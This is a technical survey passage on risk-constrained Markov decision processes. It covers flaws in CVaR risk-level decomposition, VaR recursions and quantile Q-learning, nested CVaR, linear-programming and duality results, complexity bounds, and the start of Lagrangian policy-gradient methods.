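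If the agent plays safe, half of all runs cost 0 and half cost −10, so the average over the worse half is 0. If the agent gambles, a fifth of all runs cost 50, half cost −10 and the rest cost −100. The worse half then contains the fifth that cost 50 and another three tenths that cost −10, so its average is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = 14. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help. For a fixed threshold ν, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for a mixture is the weighted average of the two separate expressions, so its minimum over ν is at least the weighted average of the two CVaRs, and the lowest achievable CVaR is 0.

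CVaR value iteration returns −4, which corresponds to a value of 4 in the original rewards, while the true value is 0. With two equally likely next states and y = 0.5, their risk levels satisfy y₁ + y₂ = 1, and y₁ is also the weight of state 1. The table shows the weighted cost for several ways of dividing the risk level.

| Level in state 1 | Play safe | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
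| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Highest value over all divisions | 0 | 14 | −4 |

At level 0.6, for example, the worst 60% of the gamble's outcomes are the 40% that cost 50 and a further 20% that cost −100, which average to 0. State 2 adds 0.4 × (−10), for a total of −4. As the level increases, the weighted cost rises to −4 at 0.6, up to which the safe action is better, and then falls as the gamble becomes better.

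The whole error is in the bottom row. A real policy has one fixed action in state 1, and its CVaR is the highest entry in that action's column. The recursion instead takes the lower entry in each row and then the highest of those, so the action can change with the division. It uses the gamble at the division that is worst for the safe action, and the safe action at the division that is worst for the gamble. It therefore computes a maximum over divisions of a minimum over policies, instead of a minimum over policies of a maximum over divisions.

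Such a swap can lower the result but never raise it, so any error is optimistic. A designer who required a CVaR of at most −2 would wrongly conclude from the recursion that some policy meets the limit. The recursion can still show that a limit is impossible to meet, because if its exact value exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. A finer grid does not remove the error, since the calculation above already uses exact levels.

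The mistake can also affect the choice of action. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, state 2 costs −200, and state 1 offers three actions: a safe one that costs 0, a moderate gamble that costs 100 or −400 with equal probability, and a bold gamble with larger stakes. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the moderate gamble is best. The worse half of its runs is the quarter that cost 100 and a quarter that cost −200, so its CVaR is −50. The recursion returns −100 and selects the safe action or the bold gamble, each with a true CVaR of 0. It never selects the moderate gamble, even though this is the only optimal action for tail fractions between 0.375 and 0.6875. Raising the stakes of the bold gamble can make the loss from a wrong choice arbitrarily large.

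### What survives

The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy. If the policy's actions do not depend on the risk level, there is no minimum to move past the maximum, and the recursion computes the policy's CVaR exactly. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. They credit comments from Yinlam Chow, the first author of the 2015 algorithm, with inspiring their paper. Their result does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost, because those methods start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev minimisation and never move a minimum past a maximum.

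For a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, dividing the risk level can fail even when evaluating a fixed policy. This measure is the highest expected cost under any reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities is at most −log y. The divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Ni and Lai proposed a similar division for entropic value-at-risk in 2022. Hau and colleagues test it on a problem with no choices, equivalent to a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, at y = 0.75. The division gives 2/3, which is the CVaR, while the entropic value-at-risk is about 0.86. They give a corrected division for fixed policies, but it also fails when used to search for the best policy.

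### The evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand (2025) trace the failure to how the recursion evaluates a policy whose actions depend on the current risk level. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, they define the evaluation gap as the difference between the value the recursion gives such a policy and the true CVaR of the runs the policy produces. Their analysis covers deterministic policies over a fixed number of steps.

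The true tail is a set of complete runs. The recursion can represent it only if one can attach a risk level to every point of every run so that three conditions hold together:

- The level starts at y and ends at 1 for a run entirely inside the tail, at 0 for a run outside it, and in between for runs that the edge of the tail splits.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the transition probabilities, equals the current level.
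- At the levels along a run, the policy prescribes the actions that the run actually contains.

Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst-case weighting of the runs admits such levels. The first counterexample shows how the conditions can conflict. Suppose the policy plays safe at levels up to 0.6 and gambles above. The recursion assigns level 0.6 to state 1, so the agent plays safe there, and the worse half of its runs are exactly those through state 1. The first two conditions then require level 1 in state 1, but the policy gambles at level 1, which violates the third condition. The recursion gives −4 and the true CVaR is 0, so the gap is 4.

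A policy that ignores the level automatically satisfies the third condition, but some policies that depend on the level also satisfy it. In the example with three actions, one such policy takes the moderate gamble at levels of 0.5 and above and plays safe below. The recursion values it at −50, which is its true CVaR and the best achievable at a tail fraction of 0.5. The recursion's policy class therefore contains the right policy, but the search doesn't select it because another policy appears to achieve −100.

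The same example shows that a single table cannot give the best action for every starting level. At a starting level of 0.25, the safe action is best in state 1. The worst quarter of all runs then comes entirely from state 1 and makes up half of the runs there, so the level in state 1 is 0.5. At a starting level of 0.5, the moderate gamble is best. The tail then contains the losing half of the runs through state 1 and half of those through state 2, so the level in state 1 is again 0.5. The table entry for state 1 at level 0.5 would therefore need to contain both actions, and a starting level of 0.75 would require the bold gamble in the same entry.

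Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, and they describe accumulated-cost methods as also limited to one level. That description seems too pessimistic, because a table covering every starting budget gives policies for a range of risk levels, as in the algorithm by Muni and colleagues.

They leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a version that reads the risk level and has no gap. If it does, the accurate versions are those with the highest reported CVaR among all that behave identically, because errors are always optimistic. Nobody has yet turned this test into an algorithm that reliably finds the optimal policy.

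### Why the division works for VaR

Write VaR(J; δ) for the smallest z with P(J > z) ≤ δ, which is the VaR at confidence level 1 − δ. The probability that J exceeds z is the average, over the next states, of the probability that it does so from each one. It is therefore at most δ exactly when one can give each next state an allowance δᵢ such that P(J > z | i) ≤ δᵢ and Σ pᵢδᵢ ≤ δ. This gives

VaR(J; δ) = min over allowances of max over i of VaR(J | i; δᵢ)

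An allowance of 1 places no limit on a state, so that state drops out of the maximum.

CVaR is computed by maximising over the ways to divide the risk level among the next states, whereas VaR is computed by minimising over them. The agent also minimises over policies, and the order of two minimisations does not affect the result. Hau and colleagues use rewards, so both become maximisations. The maximum over next states can also be swapped with the minimum over policies, because the agent chooses its action in each state separately. It can therefore achieve the lowest VaR in every state, which also makes the highest of them as low as possible.

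In the two-step example with δ = 0.05, the allowances after a first cost of 0 and a first cost of 4 can add up to 0.1. If the whole 0.1 goes to the runs that began with 4, the agent can gamble in those runs and hold the total to 4 in nine out of ten of them. After a first cost of 0, it has no allowance, so it plays safe and the total is 2. The larger of the two totals is 4. Any other division leaves too little allowance to gamble after a first cost of 4, so the agent must play safe there and the total is 6. The lowest VaR is therefore 4, and the division that achieves it gives the policy with memory that met the chance constraint in the previous section.

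Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion is correct for any finite number of steps and that a deterministic policy attains the optimum. They also correct an earlier version by Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2022), who introduced this kind of recursion under the name quantile MDP. When several numbers qualify as the same percentile, the earlier recursion computed the opposite end of the range from the one in the stated objective. Using a strict inequality in the condition on the allowances fixes this.

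### Q-learning for percentiles

Each update of this recursion searches over allowances, and the search requires the transition probabilities. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, remove both requirements by drawing the next allowance at random. Let Q(x, δ, a) be the lowest VaR at level δ that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state x. Then

Q(x, δ, a) = VaR of { D(x, a) + γ min over a′ of Q(x′, u, a′) } at level δ

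where x′ is the random next state and u is an independent number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To see why this works, fix a target for the remaining cost. From x′, the agent can meet the target only if its allowance is at least some minimum. The probability that a uniform draw falls below that minimum is the minimum itself. Taking one percentile over x′ and u together therefore adds up the allowances that the next states need, each weighted by its transition probability, and compares the sum with δ.

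When the agent acts, it chooses each new level using a target z rather than drawing it at random. The target starts as the VaR the agent expects to achieve. After incurring a cost D, the agent computes the remaining target (z − D) / γ and moves to the smallest level at which the new state can meet it. The accumulated-cost method updates its budget in the same way, so the two kinds of memory are closely related for VaR.

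To learn from samples, the algorithm uses quantile regression, which estimates a percentile by minimising a loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates. Because the risk level is continuous, Hau and colleagues restrict it to a grid and round it in either direction to obtain a pessimistic and an optimistic bound on the best VaR. A policy built from the exact pessimistic values performs at least as well as the pessimistic bound. Hau and colleagues also smooth the loss slightly to give it a single minimum, because a percentile may not be unique and the estimates could otherwise wander between several solutions.

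With the smoothed loss, the algorithm converges with probability one to a unique table of values, even without discounting. The theorem requires the usual conditions on step sizes, which also imply that the algorithm updates every combination of time, state, level and action infinitely often. It gives no rate of convergence, and because the limit is the solution for the smoothed loss, it may differ from the pessimistic bound. This difference was negligible in the experiments, where the distance to the values from dynamic programming shrank to zero as the number of samples grew, for each of four degrees of smoothing, including none.

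A separate test compared the resulting policies with five alternatives on seven small problems, using 4,096 risk levels and 10,000 simulated runs of 100 steps. At α = 0.75, the new method had the best VaR on five problems and tied for the best on the other two. On a task in which an agent walks along a cliff edge, the new method's VaR was 9.11, compared with 9.72 for both CVaR value iteration and a policy that minimises the expected cost. In a gambling problem, the 25th percentile of its discounted winnings was 4.78, compared with 3.14 for the best alternative. These margins arise mostly because the alternatives optimise criteria other than VaR.

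### Searching over targets

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) finds the optimal VaR without dividing the risk level. Its algorithm includes the remaining target in the state and improves the policy step by step. In the version for costs, each step computes the current policy's VaR, takes the next lower total cost that a run could have, and finds the policy most likely to stay at or below that total. If that policy does so with probability at least α, it has a lower VaR, and the algorithm repeats the step with it. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

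In the two-step example, the possible totals are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The policy that always gambles has a VaR of 6 at α = 0.95, so the algorithm searches for the policy most likely to keep the total at or below 4. Playing safe after 0 and gambling after 4 does so with probability 0.95, exactly the probability required. The next target is 2, but no policy keeps the total at or below 2 with a probability above 0.5, so the algorithm stops at a VaR of 4, the same answer as before.

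The procedure always ends at an optimal policy, because each round lowers the VaR and there are finitely many deterministic policies. As with other accumulated-cost methods, long runs can make the number of possible totals unmanageable. On random problems with whole-number rewards, Xia and Pan found that the procedure's average running times were comparable to those of the recursion by Li, Zhong and Brandeau. The procedure's times varied much less between problems, with a standard deviation of 1.2 against 59.7 for the recursion in the tests that varied the number of steps.

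They also treat the VaR of a single step's cost once the system has settled into its long-run behaviour. This requires no running total, and each round solves an ordinary average-cost MDP. With 100 states and 100 actions, the algorithm took 11 seconds, while solving a separate problem for every possible target took 2,280 seconds.

### Applying CVaR at every step

All the measures so far are static: one applies them once, to the total cost of a run. A nested measure applies CVaR again at every step, to the risk of what remains:

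V(x) = min over a of { D(x, a) + γ CVaR(V(x′); 1 − α) }

This is a Bellman equation on the original states. It requires no budget or changing risk level, which makes it easier to analyze how much data a learner needs. The criterion is also time-consistent, because the agent applies the same rule at every step.

A nested CVaR is a different quantity from the CVaR of the total. Suppose a run has two independent steps, each of which costs 1 with probability 0.04 and otherwise nothing, and α = 0.95. The total is 2 with probability 0.0016 and 1 with probability 0.0768. The worst 5% of runs consists of all the runs that cost 2 and enough runs that cost 1 to fill the remaining 4.84%, so the static CVaR is (0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.032. In the nested calculation, the CVaR of the second step is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8 whatever happened in the first. Adding the CVaR of the first step, which is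 also 0.8, gives a nested CVaR of 1.6.

The nested calculation treats each step as though it fell in its own worst 5%, and the effect accumulates. Over 100 such steps, the expected cost is 4, the static CVaR is about 8.5, and the nested CVaR is 80. A designer who set a limit of 10 on the nested CVaR would reject this policy, even though its static CVaR is within that limit.

The nested CVaR can also be less strict than the static CVaR. Suppose a run passes through one of two equally likely states. The first leads to a cost of 100 with probability 0.01, the second leads to a cost of 99 with probability 0.1, and the cost is otherwise zero. At α = 0.95, the static CVaR is 99.1 because the tail includes the few runs that cost 100. The nested CVaR is only 99, because the first state has a CVaR of 20 and the second has a CVaR of 99, so the tail at the outer step contains only the second state.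 The difference is small, but it shows that keeping the nested CVaR below a limit does not guarantee that the static CVaR at the same level is below it too.

In the two-step example with the safe action and the gamble, the optimal policy under the nested criterion always takes the safe action, because at the second step its CVaR is 2 and the gamble's is 6. This policy therefore has a higher mean cost than a policy with memory that achieves the same static CVaR.

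Minimising a nested VaR can produce a policy with a much higher static VaR than necessary. In the cliff-edge test by Hau and colleagues, such a policy had a static VaR of 86.10, more than nine times that of the policy from their own method. They remark that nested measures have Bellman equations but make policies harder to interpret. A nested measure suits an agent that must be able to justify its risk afresh at every step, but a limit on it does not translate directly into the fraction of runs that exceed a given cost.

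## Convexity, duality and the complexity of exact solutions

A chance constraint is linear in the trajectory distribution but usually nonconvex in the policy's parameters. It is linear in the distribution because P(J ≥ d) is the sum of p(τ) over the trajectories whose cost reaches d, where p(τ) is the probability that the policy gives to trajectory τ. Optimisation textbooks usually class chance constraints as nonconvex, which here describes the constraint as a function of the parameters. When it is nonconvex, a search over the parameters can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

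### Two ways to average policies

Suppose a delivery robot passes two junctions. At each one it can take a shortcut, with a constraint cost of 1, or a detour, with a cost of 0. If J is the total cost, the constraint P(J ≥ 2) ≤ 0.05 means the robot can take both shortcuts in at most 5% of runs. If it chooses independently at each junction, taking the shortcuts with probabilities p and q, the constraint becomes pq ≤ 0.05. The policies (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy this because they never take both shortcuts, but averaging their parameters gives (0.5, 0.5), which takes both in 25% of runs. The set of feasible values of (p, q) is therefore not convex.

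The robot could instead toss a coin before setting out and follow one of the two policies for the whole run. This averages the trajectory distributions, and the robot still never takes both shortcuts. It can get the same result without remembering the toss by taking the first shortcut with probability 0.5 and the second only if the cost so far is 0. That policy needs the augmented state, which records the remaining budget.

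The same replacement works in general. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) starts from a known theorem that a randomised policy on the augmented state can match the state-action frequencies of any policy with full memory. These frequencies are the joint probabilities of each augmented state and action at each step, and they determine both E[G] and the distribution of J. An agent that may randomise therefore gains nothing from the rest of the history. A deterministic agent can still gain from it, and the paper gives an example in which the policy uses an irrelevant past event in place of randomisation.

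### The chance constraint as a linear program

Let zₜ(x, s, a) be the probability that at step t the run is in state x with budget s and the agent takes action a. With no discounting of J, the frequencies have to satisfy a conservation rule, much like water in a network of pipes:

Σ over a of zₜ₊₁(x′, s′, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, a) zₜ(x, s, a)

The right-hand sum covers every x, s and a for which s − D(x, a) = s′. At step 0, all the probability is on the starting state with budget d. The expected cost E[G] is a weighted sum of the frequencies, and P(J ≥ d) is the total probability of ending with s ≤ 0. Minimising E[G] subject to P(J ≥ d) ≤ δ is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves to a global optimum. Dividing zₜ(x, s, a) by the total frequency of the augmented state (x, s) at step t gives the policy.

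In the two-step example from the section on the augmented state, the first step costs 0 or 4. The agent then chooses between a safe action that costs 2 and a gamble that costs 6 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Let g₀ be the probability that a run starts with a cost of 0 and the agent then gambles, and g₄ the same for a first cost of 4. Each lies between 0 and 0.5. A gamble saves 1.4 on average, so the program is

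minimise 4 − 1.4(g₀ + g₄), subject to 0.5 + 0.1g₀ − 0.9g₄ ≤ δ

For δ = 0.075, the solution is g₄ = 0.5 and g₀ = 0.25. This is the coin-tossing policy found earlier, and its mean cost is 2.95.

The problem becomes nonconvex again when the designer restricts the policy. A deterministic policy must put all the frequency of an augmented state on one action, so only the four corners of the region for g₀ and g₄ remain. A policy that sees only the original state must choose actions in the same proportions at every budget. This requirement equates products of frequencies, and such equations generally describe a curved set. Neural-network policies add further nonlinearity, even when the budget is an input.

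Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on the variance of J is not linear in the frequencies. The variance is E[J²] − (E[J])², and although both expectations are linear, the square of the second is not. Mannor and Tsitsiklis could only approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance, even for integer rewards.

### Mixing can raise CVaR

When α = 0.5, CVaR is the average cost of the worse half of all runs. A steady policy always costs 5. An erratic policy costs 10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. Both have a CVaR of 5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, a run costs 10 with probability 0.125, 5 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. The worse half consists of all the runs that cost 10 and three quarters of those that cost 5, so the CVaR of the mixture is (0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 5) / 0.5 = 6.25.

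This is consistent with the coherence of CVaR, by which diversification never hurts. Diversification averages the losses within each outcome, whereas a coin toss averages the distributions. An investor who put half the money into each of two assets with these losses would lose 7.5 with probability 0.25 and 2.5 otherwise, and the CVaR would still be 5. A robot that must pick one of two routes cannot average their losses in this way. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018) prove in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* that the CVaR of a mixture is never better than the weighted average of the separate CVaRs.

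In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the expression ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) is linear in the trajectory distribution for a fixed threshold ν, so the curvature comes from minimizing over ν. The steady policy attains its CVaR of 5 at ν = 5, where the expression equals 7.5 for the erratic policy. The erratic policy attains its CVaR at ν = 0, where the expression equals 10 for the steady policy. No single threshold minimizes the expression for both policies. The best threshold for the even mixture is 5, which gives a CVaR of 6.25, the average of 5 and 7.5.

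The policies that meet a CVaR limit therefore form a union of convex sets, one for each ν. If J has finitely many possible values, finitely many of these sets are enough, because the formula reaches its minimum at the policy's VaR, which is one of those values. One can solve a linear program for each possible value of J and keep the best solution. These programs share the same conservation constraints and differ only in the constraint that contains ν.

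The possible totals in the two-step example are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. With α = 0.95 and a CVaR limit of 8, four of the five programs have no solution. At ν = 6, only a total of 10 exceeds the threshold, so the constraint reduces to 6 + 8g₄ ≤ 8. The best policy always gambles after a cost of 0 and gambles with probability 1/2 after a cost of 4.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer use this method for problems in which a run collects a single payoff when it reaches a target state. They guess the VaR, use the linear program to select the worst 1 − α share of the probability flowing into the targets, and repeat with each payoff as the guess. The method also works for accumulated costs if the state includes the running total, because the final state then determines the total cost.

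### Why an optimal policy may toss a coin

Linearity gives strong duality for the chance constraint. If we minimize the score over all policies for each multiplier λ, the largest of these minimums equals the lowest mean cost of any policy that satisfies the constraint. In the two-step example with δ = 0.075, the minimum score is 2.85 at λ = 10, 2.95 at λ = 14 and 2.80 at λ = 20. The largest, 2.95, equals the optimal mean cost.

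Knowing the right λ doesn't immediately give the right policy. At λ = 14, the policy that always gambles, which violates the limit, has the same Lagrangian value as the policy that gambles only after a cost of 4, which stays below the limit. An algorithm that computes a deterministic policy for each λ will switch between these two however finely it adjusts λ, but the solution is an even mixture of them. The lowest cost that a deterministic policy can achieve within the limit is 3.3, which is 0.35 above the dual value.

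At least one optimal policy randomises in at most one augmented state, and only between two actions. Without the risk limit, every corner of the region defined by the conservation rules corresponds to a deterministic policy. The limit cuts this region with one flat surface, so an optimum lies either at an original corner or where the surface cuts an edge between two corners. Neighbouring corners differ only in the action at a single augmented state. The same result holds for CVaR at the best ν.

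Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that memory cannot always replace randomization. In their example, restated here in terms of costs, the agent chooses once between an action that always costs 5 and one that costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The mean cost must be at most 4 and the CVaR at α = 0.95 at most 8. The first action exceeds the limit on the mean, and the second has a CVaR of 10. Choosing the first action with probability 0.75 gives a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5. No deterministic policy can meet both limits, even with memory, because the agent has no history to remember when it chooses. With only one of the two limits, a deterministic policy would be enough, because mixing never lowers the CVaR below that of the better action.

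When the choice recurs, the agent may also have to remember the result of its coin toss. Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example with long-run average payoffs in which the agent can stay where it is or move irreversibly to the riskier side. If it tosses the coin again at every step, it almost surely moves eventually, so it has to toss once and keep to the result.

### The duality gap for CVaR

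A single multiplier can fail for CVaR. In the earlier example with the steady and erratic policies at α = 0.5, raising the rare cost from 10 to 14 makes the CVaR of the erratic policy 7. Suppose the steady policy takes 10 minutes, the erratic one takes 6, and the CVaR limit is 6. If the multiplier method may choose ν and the policy together for each λ, the steady policy scores 10 − λ and the erratic one 6 + λ. The best multiplier is λ = 2, where both score 8. This suggests that an average of 8 minutes is possible.

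An even mixture of the two policies averages 8 minutes, but its CVaR of 7.25 exceeds the limit of 6. If a mixture uses the erratic policy in a fraction q of runs, its CVaR is 5 + 4.5q for q up to two thirds and stays above 6 for larger q. The limit therefore allows q = 2/9 at most, and the best acceptable average is about 9.1 minutes. The 1.1-minute difference between this and the even mixture's average is a duality gap, which no adjustment of λ removes.

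Fixing ν first removes it. At ν = 5 the problem is linear, the right multiplier is 8/9, and the best policy is the mixture with q = 2/9. No other ν does better. With the multiplier held at 8/9, small changes in ν and q do not lower the score, but jumping to ν = 0 and the purely erratic policy does. The correct solution is therefore a local saddle point even though the global multiplier argument fails, which is one reason to accept the local guarantees of gradient methods.

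### Strong duality for one threshold at a time

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, build an algorithm on this order of operations. Optimized certainty equivalents are risk measures of the Rockafellar–Uryasev form in which other functions may replace the scaled excess. They prove strong duality for each fixed threshold, then optimise over the threshold outside the exchange of policy and multiplier. This result, which they call parameterised strong duality, requires a range of thresholds that includes an optimal one, and every threshold in the range must have some policy that meets the constraints with a margin. If a neural network can represent any policy to within an error ε, the remaining gap is at most proportional to ε / (1 − γ).

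Their CVaR applies to the cost of a single step, drawn at random from all steps and runs with less weight on later steps. For fixed ν, the constraint is then an expected sum of the modified step cost ν + (D − ν)⁺ / (1 − α), so the agent doesn't need to track a running total. However, this CVaR does not depend on whether costs are concentrated in the same run. Suppose each run lasts ten steps. One policy incurs a cost of 1 at every step in a tenth of its runs, while another incurs a cost of 1 at a single random step in every run. Each step costs 1 with probability 0.1 under both policies, so their per-step CVaRs are equal. Without discounting, J is 10 in a tenth of runs under the first policy and always 1 under the second.

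The algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for the current λ and ν with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning method, and using sampled runs to adjust λ and ν slightly. Lee and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, it converges to a nearly stationary point in a number of updates that can grow as the eighth power of the inverse accuracy. They acknowledge that the method is slower than ones that ignore risk, because each update needs a nearly optimal policy.

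They tested it on four simulated navigation tasks, with noise added to the agent's actions and a cost of 1 for every step that broke a rule. Over the last ten evaluation episodes, the mean cost per episode was zero on all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for PPO without constraints. The reward fell from 24.29 to 2.58 on a button-pressing task and from 60.18 to 39.19 on a circling task, but rose from 0.93 to 2.42 on a pushing task. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence about the tail, since they exclude only violation rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. The CVaR of a cost that is either 0 or 1 is also just its mean divided by 1 − α, up to a maximum of 1, so on these tasks any CVaR limit below 1 is equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The experiments that limited a robot's speed are better evidence on risk. In those, ν settled at the intended upper percentile of the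 speeds recorded after training.

Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally. If this means fixing λ before choosing both ν and the policy, the example with the 9.1-minute optimum indicates that strong duality can fail. Suppose the agent in that example chooses once, at the start, and the resulting cost and travel time recur at every step. For a discount factor close to 1, the per-step CVaRs and the duality gap are almost the same as in the original example.

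### How hard exact answers are to compute

The linear programs give exact answers but can be enormous, because the underlying problem is hard even for a chain with no decisions. Suppose such a chain has n steps, and step i costs rᵢ or 0 with equal probability. The total cost J is the sum of a random subset of the numbers rᵢ, so P(J ≥ d) is the share of the 2ⁿ subsets whose sums reach d. Deciding whether such a share exceeds a given value is PP-hard, which means at least as hard as any question about whether a majority of exponentially many cases pass a quick test. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, credit Haase and Kiefer with the result that makes single percentile constraints PP-hard.

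The expected excess in the CVaR formula, E[(J − ν)⁺], is also hard to compute. In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) study the expected total reward minus a linear penalty for falling below a fixed threshold, which is the same kind of term for rewards as the excess is for costs. Deciding whether this penalized reward exceeds a bound is PP-hard even in acyclic Markov chains.

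These results concern exact answers, but an estimate is often good enough, and for one fixed policy, 10,000 simulated runs estimate a probability to within about 0.01. The hardness also depends on large numbers. With 40 steps and whole-number costs up to 1,000, there are about a trillion subsets but at most 40,001 totals, and a program can update the probability of each total at every step. Such an algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows polynomially with the numerical values of the costs, not with their number of digits. Baier and colleagues give one for optimising their penalised reward. The linear program for a chance constraint also becomes pseudo-polynomial with whole-number costs, because a run of T steps with costs between −K and K has at most 2KT + 1 totals.

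This workaround requires a policy that can use the total reward so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether a policy can meet given limits on mean and variance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If the policy can use only the time and the original state, the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Their proof constructs a problem in which the total reward must be exactly zero in every run. A clause of a logical formula is selected at random, and the agent picks a variable in it, which yields +1 or −1 and leads to a state for that variable. There the agent must choose the opposite reward. An agent that knows the total can cancel it, but one that knows only the variable has to fix one choice that works for every clause that leads there, which amounts to finding values that make the whole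 formula true. The theorem covers limits on variance and does not directly settle the case of a one-sided limit on J.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question in November 2026, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, an article on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reaction to recent AI proofs. NP-hardness does not mean that a computer must try nearly every answer. The exponential time hypothesis holds that some problems require this, but OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in October 2026 that one of their AI models had disproved it. Three researchers helping to organise an independent review discuss the announcements in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

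When runs have no fixed maximum length, the difficulty depends on the exact question. Piribauer and Baier (2024) review earlier results for the total cost accumulated until a run reaches a goal in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*, and add their own for costs that can be positive or negative. In the table, PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem solvable with polynomial memory, EXPTIME-complete means among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and undecidable means that no algorithm solves every case.

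| Does some policy meet this requirement? | Costs | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the mean, VaR and CVaR of one final payoff or long-run average | any sign | polynomial time | Křetínský and Meggendorfer |
| CVaR limits on several such payoffs | any sign | NP-hard | Křetínský and Meggendorfer |
| Probability that one total stays within a limit | non-negative | exponential time, PSPACE-hard | Piribauer and Baier |
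| Probability that one total satisfies a logical combination of limits | non-negative | EXPTIME-complete | Piribauer and Baier |
| CVaR of one total | non-negative | exponential time | Piribauer and Baier |
| Either the probability or the CVaR of one total | both signs | Positivity-hard | Piribauer and Baier |
| Percentile limits on several totals | non-negative | PSPACE-hard | Randour and colleagues |
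| Percentile limits on several totals | both signs | undecidable | Randour and colleagues |

The change from polynomial time to NP-hardness for CVaR follows from the mixing example. The steady policy and the original erratic one both satisfy a CVaR limit of 5, but every mixture of them violates it, so the limit forces a yes-or-no decision. Křetínský and Meggendorfer encode a logical formula by using one payoff and one such limit for each true-or-false variable. If the number of payoffs is fixed, the problem in which a run collects its payoffs at a target state can again be solved in polynomial time.

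For several non-negative totals, Randour and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and exponential in the size of the query, which includes the number of constraints and the digits of their limits. This is promising for a large model with a few small limits. Discounted totals are harder, and the exact problem for several of them is linked to a long-standing open question. They solve an approximate version that answers correctly except when a policy's costs fall within a chosen small distance of the limits.

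A linear recurrence, such as the rule that produces the Fibonacci numbers, computes each term as a fixed weighted sum of the preceding few. The Positivity problem is to decide whether every term is non-negative, and no known algorithm solves it in every case. A problem is Positivity-hard if an algorithm for it would also solve the Positivity problem. Piribauer and Baier construct small MDPs whose optimal values follow a given recurrence, which makes it Positivity-hard to decide whether the best achievable probability or CVaR exceeds a given value.

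*A Survey of the Skolem and Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (Bacik, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) still described the Positivity problem as open in July 2026. The related Skolem problem asks whether some term is zero, and a method for deciding Positivity would also decide Skolem. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) notes that no method is known for the Skolem problem even when each term depends only on the previous five. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026) still listed the Skolem problem as open in November.

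The obstacle is that costs of both signs let the running total rise or fall without bound, so the augmented state can take infinitely many values. With non-negative costs, a run that has exceeded its limit can never return below it, so one extra state can represent all such runs. A time-out also removes the obstacle, because a run of bounded length has finitely many possible totals. Chow and colleagues assume a maximum length, so their constrained problems are always decidable when the model is known and its numbers are rational, although the linear programs may be too large to solve.

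## Policy gradient and actor-critic methods with a Lagrange multiplier

Unlike the linear programs of the previous section, gradient methods do not require known transition probabilities or a state space small enough to list. They run the current policy, record the costs and adjust the policy's parameters θ, the threshold ν and the multiplier λ in small steps. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, introduced these three updates for problems in which the objective and the constraint use the same cost. The later paper by Chow and colleagues separates the two costs and adds chance constraints.

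### Three gradients

The score is the Lagrangian for the CVaR constraint, as in the first section:

L(θ, ν, λ) = E[G] + λ ( ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / (1 − α) − d )

The algorithm moves θ and ν downhill on this score and λ uphill, so it needs a slope for each.

The slope in θ is the hardest, because θ affects the score only through the probabilities of the trajectories. Let p(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the current policy, and f(τ) any quantity computed from the trajectory. Then

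∇E[f] = Σ ∇p(τ) f(τ) = Σ p(τ) (∇p(τ) / p(τ)) f(τ) = E[ f(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

This is the likelihood-ratio trick. It turns the slope of an average into another average, which the agent can estimate by running the policy. The logarithm of p(τ) is a sum of the logarithms of the transition probabilities and of the action probabilities μ(aₖ | xₖ; θ). Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so

∇log p(τ) = Σ ∇log μ(aₖ | xₖ; θ)

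and the unknown transition probabilities drop out. As a check, suppose an agent chooses once, taking an action that costs 3 with probability p and otherwise one that costs 1. The mean cost is 1 + 2p, with slope 2. The derivative of the logarithm is 1/p for the first action and −1/(1 − p) for the second, so the average is p × 3/p − (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p) = 2.

Applied to the Lagrangian, the trick gives

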